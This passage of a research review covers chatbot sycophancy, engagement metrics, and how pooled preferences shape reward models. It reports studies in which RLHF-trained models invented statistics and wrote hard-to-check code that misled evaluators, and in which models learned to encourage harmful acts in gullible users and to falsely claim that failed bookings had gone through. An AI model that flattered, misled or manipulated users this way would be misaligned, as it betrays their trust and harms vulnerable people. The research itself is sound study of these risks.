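It is less clear how much of the difference comes from flattery. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because participants often read neutral replies as approval, so some of the gap may come from the critical chatbot persuading people that they were wrong. It was also impossible to check who was at fault in the live chats. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint of the same title that they asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes. A participant who had done nothing wrong lost little by deciding not to apologise.

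The experiments also cannot show what happens over months of use. Participants answered questions, mostly about their intentions, right after a single exchange. Some may have apologised the next day after talking to a friend, and others may have grown tired of a chatbot that always took their side.

### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

A newer set of studies covers a longer period and includes a neutral chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about doubtful decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do some harm. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o, and a second step removed validating language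 from the neutral one's replies.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a 7-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70). But they spent no less time with other people, their emotional well-being was no worse, and they showed no measurable loss of intellectual humility. The measured harm was therefore small, and the three-week study was too short to show whether it would grow.

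Friends can correct a chatbot's bad advice only if the user still asks them. In a separate study of 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation made participants feel that they had already talked the problem through. They also expected that getting a friend or partner to understand it would take more effort. Both effects were small.

Ibrahim and colleagues also asked 1,099 people about conflicts after a single conversation. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who had used the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing the other side. The questions differed from those Cheng and colleagues used, so this is not a direct replication, but it adds to the suspicion that the critical chatbot produced some of the effect in the earlier experiments.

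### When behaviour is a poor guide to preference

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use a mathematical model to explain how even a well-meaning platform can serve its users badly. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping somebody would take the bowl away.

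In their model, a user with two selves looks at a series of items, such as posts or videos. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item while it remains interested, and gives up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, it stays interested with probability q. The impulsive self continues to the next item with probability p, whether or not the reflective self wants to.

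A visit then has two phases. The reflective self's interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net value of v − W. Impulse then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs her W. Adding the phases together gives:

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self stays away altogether. The table shows examples with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

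| Content | q | p | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| More tempting | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Much more tempting | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Slightly more tempting still | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

Two changes to the content each lengthen the average session from five items to six. One raises the user's net benefit from 2.5 to 3, while the other, which makes the content more tempting, cuts it to 1.5. A platform that measures only session length would find both equally successful in an A/B test. If the platform kept making the content more tempting, sessions would grow to 7.5 items and then the user would suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only how tempting the content is, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit.

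Session length and benefit to users do not always conflict. In one case covered by the same research, content becomes more valuable as it becomes more tempting. Longer sessions can then go with greater benefit up to a point, after which sessions keep getting longer but the benefit falls. A platform would need other information, such as users' own later judgments, to know which side of that point it was on.

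The longer conversations at Chai and Meta could have come about either way. But the model assumes that people can estimate whether a visit is worthwhile for them and will leave if it isn't. Cheng and colleagues found that participants frequently described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Someone who mistakes flattery for impartial advice has no reason to leave, even on reflection.

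### Evidence from Twitter

Social media offers evidence that people's behaviour can differ from what they say they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm chose for users with those they would have seen in reverse-chronological order. The algorithm amplified emotional tweets that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked.

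The researchers then examined what would happen if the ranking used people's stated preferences. Users would see less content that was angry, partisan or hostile, but might see more that supported their existing views. Asking users what they want could therefore correct for some impulsive behaviour and still reward agreement. This applies only partly to chatbots, because a ranking algorithm selects posts that people have already written, while training changes what a model writes.

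### When users cannot tell that an answer is wrong

People can also approve of a bad answer because it looks like a good one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes this more common. They trained small language models (about 7 billion parameters) on two tasks with known correct answers: answering questions about a long passage and arguing for the answer, and writing short programs.

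For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on votes by Chatbot Arena visitors and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, the reward depended on whether the code passed two simple tests, which was close to how the evaluators checked programs. The researchers did not design any of these rewards to encourage deception.

The researchers then paid 35 people to judge answers to the reading questions and 10 students to judge the programs. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

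| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. With the Chatbot Arena reward, that share fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment. The reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed every test the evaluators thought to try. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model's answers improved and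 its mistakes misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to come from the flawed rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The conditions made the evaluators easy to mislead. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long to read carefully in three minutes. Even before RLHF, the evaluators misjudged more than 40% of the reading questions. The original models argued so badly that some contradicted themselves, so part of the change may be a general improvement in fluency. But many users are in a similar position when they ask about something they do not understand and have little time to check the answer.

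### Learning which users to flatter

A chatbot often has information about the person who will rate it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could learn to exploit this information. They used KTO to train Llama 3 8B in repeated rounds on positive and negative feedback from users simulated by other language models.

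The researchers chose four situations where they expected trouble. In one, a user told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved if the chatbot encouraged it. In another, a booking assistant failed to make a booking and the user could not see the error. Within a few rounds of training, the therapy chatbot was encouraging harmful behaviour and the booking assistant was claiming that failed bookings had gone through.

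In a more realistic version of the therapy experiment, as few as 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement and the rest rewarded sound advice. Background information in the prompt hinted at the type of user, for example by describing the person as gullible or independent. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and behaved properly with everyone else. It still treated the two groups differently when the clue had nothing to do with gullibility.

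Such a small group can have this effect because training can produce different behaviour for different prompts. In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, rewards for other prompts do not affect the probabilities of the answers to a given prompt. If the prompt reveals that the user is susceptible, the approval of the other 98% does not affect the answer she gets. Information that an assistant stores about its users could reveal this susceptibility.

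Mixing in safety examples did little to reduce the behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations often worked better, but in the booking task the filtered model stopped lying about the booking and began to talk users out of their trips, which would be harder to detect. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with a user population in which 2% were susceptible scored the same as the original model.

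The main weakness of the experiment by Williams and colleagues is its simulated users. The researchers designed the users' reactions so that harmful answers would earn approval, whereas some real people would react with alarm. A company would also normally combine user feedback with other rewards. Williams and colleagues got similar results with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but they did not train on feedback from real people, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult. No direct replication of their experiment, or of Wen and colleagues', seems to have appeared. Both are early demonstrations that the problem can arise, and neither shows how common it is in products.

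### The case for trusting users

Users know why they asked a question, and Han and colleagues call them "the people who matter most". Some evidence suggests that users also know what they are choosing. In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them. These people tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than those who chose the other chatbots to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People who wanted objective advice were more likely to choose the challenging chatbot.

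In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, each person saw only one version of the advice, and many mistook flattery for objectivity. Side-by-side choices may therefore give a company better information than ratings of single answers, because users can see an alternative. But training a single model on the choices in Ibrahim and colleagues' study would still push it towards flattery.

Raters are not a reliable alternative to users. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had relevant experience and a financial incentive to be accurate, and the trained models still misled them. Raters do have one advantage over users, because the model usually has no information about the person judging its answer. It can learn to exploit weaknesses that most raters share, but it cannot adapt to one rater as it can to a user.

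Warmth can be valuable even when it brings no better advice. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt better after talking to the sycophantic chatbot and rated it higher for understanding, care and recognition of their strengths. People mainly want these things from friends and family, but a chatbot can provide them at any hour. After three weeks, however, these people's well-being was no higher than that of people who used the other chatbots, so the study provides no evidence that the comfort led to lasting improvements.

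A chatbot can also be warm without endorsing everything the user does. In one of the imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues varied the reply's tone separately from its content. Endorsement affected how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, but a friendly tone had no detectable effect on either. A company could in principle keep the warmth and remove the unearned approval, though the two may be hard to separate, because models that researchers trained to sound warm also became less accurate.

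Some object that overriding users' choices is paternalistic, and this objection is the hardest to settle with data. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. Their mathematics does not establish this, and a user could reasonably reject it. A user who spends an evening in trivial conversation has not made a mistake just because she would have felt prouder of reading a book. Cheng and colleagues treat being less willing to apologise as harmful, but people disagree about when an apology is due. A company that trained its model to resist what users choose would be applying its own view of a good life to a very large number of people.

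This objection is strongest when users understand what they are giving up. Someone who knows that a chatbot will take her side, and wants comfort more than advice, has made a choice that deserves some respect. The objection has little force in the cases of the booking assistant and the invented statistics. Nobody who asks for a ticket wants a false confirmation, so correcting those faults gives users what they asked for.

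Concerns about paternalism do not cover harm to other people. Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for her own good. When a user asks a chatbot about a quarrel, the answer can also affect the other person, who may be waiting for an apology but does not rate the answer. A reward based on the user's approval gives that person's interests no weight unless the user cares about them.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering a choice of chatbot styles is unlikely to be enough, because most people will choose the flattering one, and that developers will probably have to change the models themselves. This conclusion depends on that choice usually being a mistake. Their main evidence that the flattering style has a downside is a 0.19-point difference in social satisfaction and a greater willingness to seek advice from a chatbot, though some users would consider the latter an improvement.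 A more informative study would let people use each style for several months, show them how its advice had turned out, and then ask which they wanted to keep.

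## What does a single reward do when people disagree?

When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose between three chatbots, only a little over half picked the sycophantic one. A company that trains one model on choices like these has to combine them into a single score for each answer, and the fitting procedure determines how much each person's preferences count.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input. The main example is the judge's identity, because companies pool comparisons anonymously. Other examples are a lapse of attention, the time of year, and the instructions the judge was following.

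In the researchers' hypothetical example, a company with a chatbot that helps students apply to college asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and would rather read something else. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers the benefit by one point for 80% of students and raises it by 20 points for the other 20%. On average, mentioning it raises the benefit by 3.2 points per student. But if all students choose the answer that suits them, answers that mention the grant lose 80% of comparisons. The reward model then scores them 1.39 below answers that don't, and training teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out.

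Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied a real dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. They trained reward models on each half and on the pooled data, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful reply above the safe one 52.4% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness 3.7%, and the pooled one 25.1%. On ordinary prompts, the pooled model identified the more helpful answer 68.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the helpfulness model. The pooled model in effect applied a mix of the two standards, which no crowdworker had been asked to do.

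### Pooling as an election

The compromise follows a known voting rule, the Borda count, which gives an option one point for every rival it beats on each ballot. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count if it has unlimited comparisons, every pair is equally likely to come up, and each answer can receive any score.

This happens because training adjusts each answer's score until its average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. Raising a score always raises the predicted rate, so the answer with the higher average win rate gets the higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on ranking tournament players.

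Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five voters and three colours.

| Voters | Ranking | Points for red | Points for blue | Points for green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Red, green, blue | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | Blue, red, green | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | | 7 | 6 | 2 |

Red gets the highest reward, although three of the five voters put blue first. If each pair of colours comes up equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores place red 0.31 above blue and green 1.24 below blue. These scores imply that red beats blue 58% of the time, but blue actually beats red 60% of the time. This error occurs because red beats green on every ballot, which raises red's score, while blue beats green on only three. If the policy starts out equally likely to name each colour, training at β = 5 makes it answer red 82% of the time and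 blue 18%.

So pooling does not always favour the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours answers that are broadly acceptable over answers with strong but narrower support. Red is nobody's last choice, while blue is the last choice of two voters. The Borda count can protect a minority from an answer it dislikes, but it can also favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

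The result also depends on green, which no voter ranks first. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two. Every voter ranks green directly below red, as they might if green were a clumsier paraphrase of red. Language models often produce such paraphrases, so the winning answer can depend on how many versions of each answer happened to be in the comparison data. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but developers would have to decide which answers count as similar.

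A routine step in preparing the data can also change the winner. Some developers collect several judgments on each pair and keep only the majority verdict. Blue wins both of its contests by majority, so a reward model trained on these verdicts would rank it first. Halpern and colleagues identify this as the Copeland rule, a different voting rule that counts how many head-to-head contests an option wins.

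The Borda count also rewards people for lying. If the three supporters of blue claim to prefer green to red, the totals become six for blue, five for green and four for red, and blue wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that judges have the same incentive when a company trains on their comparisons. An organised group of users could promote the answer it wants by always voting against that answer's strongest rival.

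### When the minority disappears

With only two possible answers, the Borda count and majority rule give the same winner. As before, how often the model still produces the losing answer depends on β and on the starting model. If 60% of judges prefer answer X and 40% prefer Y, the score gap is 0.41.

| Optimisation pressure β | Share of X after training, if it began at 50% | Share of X after training, if it began at 30% |
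|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 39% |
| 5 | 88% | 76% |
| 10 | 98% | 96% |

At β = 10, a user who prefers Y sees it in only about one response in 60. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme form of this imbalance "preference collapse" and attributes it to the KL penalty, which pulls the policy towards the starting model's habits rather than the division of opinion among users. Even a perfectly accurate reward model would not prevent it. At β = 1, the output matches the 60/40 split only if the starting model produces X and Y equally often. Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty that would make the output match the split.

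Matching the split gives fewer users the answer they prefer. If 60% of users prefer X and the model gives X 60% of the time to everyone, a random user has a 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, chance of getting the answer she prefers. Always giving X would please 60%. Preference collapse therefore satisfies users better on a single question, as long as they all care equally about the answer. The objection to it is stronger when the same people are in the minority on question after question, because they almost never get the answer they want.

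How often this happens depends on the prompts, the values of β that companies use and how the judges are divided, so researchers can't work it out from the formula alone. They have to measure it by comparing trained models' opinions with the public's.

### Does a vote record how much people care?

The 60/40 example also leaves out the strength of each preference. Suppose that 60% of users favour X by 0.2 points and 40% favour Y by 2 points. Averaged over all users, Y is better by 0.68 points. Whether the votes reflect this depends on how people choose.

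| Group | Preference | Votes for X if people choose consistently | Votes for X if people choose noisily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of users | X by 0.2 | 100% | 55% |
| 40% of users | Y by 2 | 0% | 12% |
| All users | Y by 0.68 on average | 60% | 38% |

Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer answer X and 40% strongly prefer answer Y. If everyone always chooses the answer they prefer, X wins. If each person instead chooses noisily, following their own Bradley-Terry model, the 60% choose almost at random while the 40% nearly always choose Y, so Y wins. Some of the noise in people's choices therefore carries useful information about how strongly they prefer an answer.

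Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, if people choose consistently, each person contributes only an answer's percentile in her own ranking to its Borda count. If two students each rank a different answer first, both answers gain the same amount, even if one would change a student's life and the other student only slightly prefers hers to the rest. The researchers note that ignoring how strongly people feel also has advantages, because a system that gave full weight to intensity could end up serving the people with the most extreme preferences, which "could be quite dangerous". They also find that the reward model normally still ranks answers by average utility if people's departures from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition, because opinions about it vary far more than opinions about ordinary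 advice.

Noisy choices reflect how strongly people prefer an answer only up to a point, because nobody can choose an answer more than 100% of the time. If 60% of users favour X by 2 points and 40% favour Y by 6, Y is better by 1.2 points on average, but X gets 53% of the votes. X would also get 53% if every user favoured it by 0.12 points. A company that saw only the vote share could not distinguish these two populations, even though Y is better on average for the first and X is better for the second. Halpern and colleagues note that such pairs of populations always exist unless the chance of choosing an answer rises linearly with the strength of the preference.

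Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population, under some conditions on the structure of those preferences. A product with user accounts could link the judgments each person makes, but a pooled reward model does not use that link.

### How much benefit can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the worst possible loss with a ratio called distortion. They divide the highest average utility developers could achieve if they knew everybody's preferences exactly by the average utility a training method delivers. They look for the population that makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 1 means no utility is lost, and a distortion of 3 means users get a third of what they could have had.

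In their model, each answer X has a value u(X) between 0 and 1 for each user, and a user picks X over Y with probability σ(η × (u(X) − u(Y))), where σ is the logistic function and η measures how consistently people choose. (Gölz and colleagues call η β, but this report uses β for optimisation pressure, which is unrelated.) At η = 5, a user who values X a full point more than Y picks X 99% of the time, and one who values it a tenth of a point more picks it 62% of the time.

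A hypothetical example shows why some loss is unavoidable. One excellent answer is worth one point to 2.5% of users and nothing to the rest. Hundreds of mediocre answers are each worth 0.01 points to the other 97.5% and nothing to the small group. When users compare the excellent answer with a mediocre one at η = 5, the small group almost always picks the excellent answer, while everyone else picks the mediocre one very slightly more than half the time, so the vote is tied. The mediocre answers also tie with one another, so no method can find the excellent answer except by luck, although its average utility is about 2.5 times as high as that of any other.

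Gölz and colleagues prove that this is the general limit when each user supplies one comparison. No method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η)

which is 2.53 at η = 5 and about 5 at η = 10. The limit rises with η because more consistent users reveal less about how much they care. In older voting theory, which assumes perfectly consistent voters, the unavoidable loss also grows with the number of options.

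The researchers then compare RLHF with this limit. They also examine Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that looks for a mix of answers no other mix can beat in a majority of comparisons. The table gives the worst-case distortion when η is large.

| Method | No penalty for leaving the starting model | Policy must stay near the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Best any method can guarantee | About η/2 | About η/2 |
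| Nash learning | About η/2 | About η/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about η, at most a multiple of η² | Exponential in η or worse |

Without the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, RLHF's guarantee is at least about twice as bad as the best possible one. With it, the loss can grow exponentially, and Gölz and colleagues find that for some ways of choosing the pairs, the loss has no limit for a given η. Since companies nearly always use the penalty, this looks like a serious case against RLHF.

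### Is RLHF a decent way to maximise average utility?

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, attributes the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the starting model gives, rather than to a basic property of RLHF. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both this paper and the one it replies to, so the reply is more a refinement than a rebuttal.

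The colour example shows that a mismatch between the comparison data and the starting model's answers can reverse which answer the trained model favours. Suppose the starting model says only red or blue, in equal shares, but the comparison data came from elsewhere and include green. Red gets the higher score because it always beats green, an answer this model never gives, and at β = 5 the trained model says red 82% of the time. Had people compared only red and blue, the trained model would have said blue 88% of the time.

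Oko and colleagues show that, in a representative case, the worst-case distortion grows roughly in proportion to η × B, where B is the limit on the natural logarithm of the ratio between an answer's share of the comparison data and its share of the starting model's output. B is 2.3 if no answer is more than ten times as common in one as in the other, and 6.9 if the limit is a thousand times. The worst-case distortion therefore grows slowly unless the mismatch is extreme. When every answer has the same share in both, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee.

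The disagreement is then mostly about where the comparisons come from. Gölz and colleagues allow any difference between the starting model and the comparison data, while the favourable result holds only when the two are close. The reply also assumes that developers clip the rewards (cap extreme scores), which the earlier paper's version of RLHF does not include.

Hearts and thumbs rate a deployed model's own answers, so they should match that model well if the company trains it soon afterwards. A mismatch is more likely with Nvidia's reward model, which learned partly from LMArena votes on many companies' models, and with the open reward model that the *Rufus-Air* team reused, which was built from other people's data. The developers of these systems haven't published enough information to calculate B.

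The two papers share assumptions that simplify their proofs but make the results harder to apply. They analyse worst cases, and an ordinary population may lose much less. They also measure every user's utility on the same scale from 0 to 1, so no user can gain or lose more than one point, however much is at stake for her.

Even a perfect distortion of 1 would not protect minorities. An answer worth 0.6 to 90% of users and nothing to the other 10% has an average utility of 0.54, which beats an answer worth 0.5 to everybody. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that the guarantee for Nash learning covers the whole population, not groups within it. The reply by Oko and colleagues calls RLHF a "decent utilitarian aligner" in its title, and "utilitarian" is an important qualifier because their result is about average utility.

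### Can a reward model overrule everyone?

Economists often judge voting rules by whether they satisfy basic requirements, called axioms, instead of by average utility. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two such axioms to reward models. Pareto optimality, or unanimity, requires that if every judge prefers answer A to answer B, A gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority verdicts on all pairs form a single consistent ranking, the scores follow that ranking.

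In the five-voter example, the Bradley-Terry scores violate majority consistency. Majorities prefer blue to red, blue to green and red to green, which gives the ranking blue, red, green, but the scores put red first. Unanimity cannot be violated in that example because each colour can receive any score. Real reward models compute scores from features that many answers share. This lets them score answers nobody has rated, but it also means that they cannot set each answer's score independently.

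A hypothetical reward model scores answers only on how chatty and how complete they are. All the judges value completeness a little, but they care more about chattiness, which 80% dislike and 20% enjoy. They compare answers A and B on three prompts, with the same number of comparisons for each prompt.

| Prompt | How A differs from B | Judges who prefer A | Score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
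| 1 | 2 points chattier | 20% | −1.55 |
| 2 | 1 point chattier, 1 point more complete | 20% | −1.09 |
| 3 | 0.1 points more complete | 100% | −0.03 |

On the third prompt, the model ranks B above A, although every judge prefers A. The best-fitting weights are −0.78 for each point of chattiness and −0.32 for each point of completeness, so the model penalizes completeness. This error comes from the first two prompts. A lost as many votes for one extra point of chattiness on prompt 2 as it did for two extra points on prompt 1, because the judges choose consistently regardless of the size of the difference. The model can fit this result only by penalizing the extra completeness. The unanimous votes on prompt 3 favor a higher weight on completeness, but their effect is too weak to correct the error because the answers there differ so little.

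Ge and colleagues prove that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, failures like this can occur with any of a broad family of training losses, including the Bradley-Terry one. This can happen even if each judge's own preferences fit a weighted sum of the same features. In that case, any one judge's score would respect unanimity, but minimising the loss does not always find a score that does. Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended the result to more flexible reward models.

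These theorems show that a bad case exists, but they don't show that it is common. Judges are rarely unanimous, and when they are, the answers usually differ by more than in the third prompt. The failure matters more for what it suggests can happen to smaller majorities, which have even less influence on the shared weights.

Several methods avoid these failures. Ge and colleagues themselves adapted a voting rule that satisfies both axioms, as *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, cite work by Hollender and Kraiczy that does the same by reweighting comparisons in the Bradley-Terry loss. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) replaces the loss with a set of constraints. Any reward that meets all of them satisfies unanimity and majority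 consistency, and also ranks first any answer that beats every rival head to head.

Another reply, based on a 2025 result cited by Dong and colleagues, is that ordinary RLHF does respect pairwise majorities if each comparison has only one judge, as most did for InstructGPT. But with only one vote recorded on each pair, the majority in the data may be just one person's opinion.

### When majorities go in circles

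Sometimes no ranking can match the majority's preference on every pair of options. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with three people. Ana ranks the colours red, blue, green; Bob ranks them green, red, blue; and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a circle, known as a Condorcet cycle.

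A single score cannot represent a cycle. To reproduce each two-to-one majority, the reward model would have to score red 0.69 above blue, blue 0.69 above green and green 0.69 above red, which would put red 2.08 above itself. The best it can do is score all three equally. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that small accidents of training would then raise one colour's score slightly above the others, and strong optimisation would make that colour the trained model's usual answer.

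Dong and colleagues cite a finding that, if judges' preferences follow no particular pattern, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty as the number of judges grows. Their own paper examines the effect of giving a reward model a more detailed representation of the answers. A crude representation treats different answers as identical and so misses real preferences between them. Adding detail reduces this problem but exposes more cycles, which no score can fit. In experiments on synthetic data and on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, so a more detailed reward model can fit a divided public's preferences worse.

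## Do models trained on pooled preferences favour majority values?

In theory, training on pooled judgments can produce a model that almost always gives the majority's answer, even when the majority among the judges is modest. Studies of real models partly support this. They find that models match some groups' opinions better than others' and that training after pretraining makes their answers less varied. It is less clear that human preferences cause models to favour some groups' opinions, and the favoured opinions are often not those of a majority in any country.

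### Whose opinions do models express?

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions to nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The Pew Research Center had asked Americans the same questions, on subjects from abortion to automation. For each question, the researchers compared the probability a model gave to each answer with the share of people who chose it, both in the whole public and in 60 groups within it.

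Their score measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Moving it from "a great deal" to "a fair amount" counts as one step, and moving it all the way to "not at all" counts as several. With N ordered answers, the score for a question is

1 − (average steps moved) / (N − 1)

A score of 1 is a perfect match. Each of the 60 groups matched the overall public better than any of the models did. The table shows how well two OpenAI models matched particular groups. OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 on human feedback, while davinci was only pretrained.

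| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The feedback-trained model matched every group less well, but the drop was smaller for liberals and high earners. Much of the overall drop probably reflects confidence, because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer. If 60% of the public answer yes to a question, a model that says yes 99% of the time scores 0.61, while one that says yes half the time scores 0.90, even though the confident model agrees with the majority. A low score therefore does not show that a model's opinions are unusual.

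Those models are long out of date, and the questions covered only the United States. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 newer models with 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The participants read everyday requests to a chatbot, such as one for travel recommendations, and chose between responses that reflected different values. These values varied along two scales, one from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. A GPT-4o judge placed the models' answers to the same requests on both scales.

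People's values varied widely in all five countries, with the largest number of people near the middle. When the models answered in English, nearly all their scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring models. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. A model that followed the typical participant would have given balanced answers, so these models were not reproducing the majority's values.

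The 41% is a rough figure. Each participant's position on a scale depends on only about seven choices, so some of the variation between people is due to chance. The models' scores average over every request, which makes the models look more uniform than the people.

Other evidence shows that the language of the question matters. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far models leaned towards Russia or Ukraine in different languages. Across 35 countries, the models tended to lean more towards Russia in the local language where the public viewed Russia more favourably (a correlation of 0.57). In this case, the models seem to pick up the opinions of people who write in each language, which feedback from English-speaking raters would not explain.

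### How far can survey answers be trusted?

Santurkar and colleagues measured models' lean with multiple-choice questions, which few users ask a chatbot, and left open whether the same lean would appear in ordinary conversation. Later researchers have found that small changes of wording can alter a model's answer. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), which put real Swiss ballot proposals to current models, concludes that a model's measured political lean depends on how it is measured. Grok and Mistral, for example, voted no about equally often on progressive and conservative proposals, which looks more like caution about change than ideology. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), in its review of earlier work, cites a similar finding that most models favour particular policies, but that there is too little evidence to say they have a consistent political worldview.

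Results also depend on how researchers extract a model's answers. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), models stated a full distribution of answers in words. Claude 3.5 scored 92.5 out of 100 for matching Americans aged 18 to 29 and 92.1 for matching those over 65, so it had almost no lean by age. The small open model OLMo 2 scored 68.9 and 62.1.

A model can also predict a group's opinion accurately without expressing that opinion by default. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 estimated how groups had answered recent opinion surveys. They scored 79% to 83% on the direction of 382 group differences, with half credit when they gave the national figure unchanged. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) compared models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with surveys from 40 countries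 and found that the models were better at identifying where a society's values stood than at tracking how those values had changed.

### Does preference training cause the lean?

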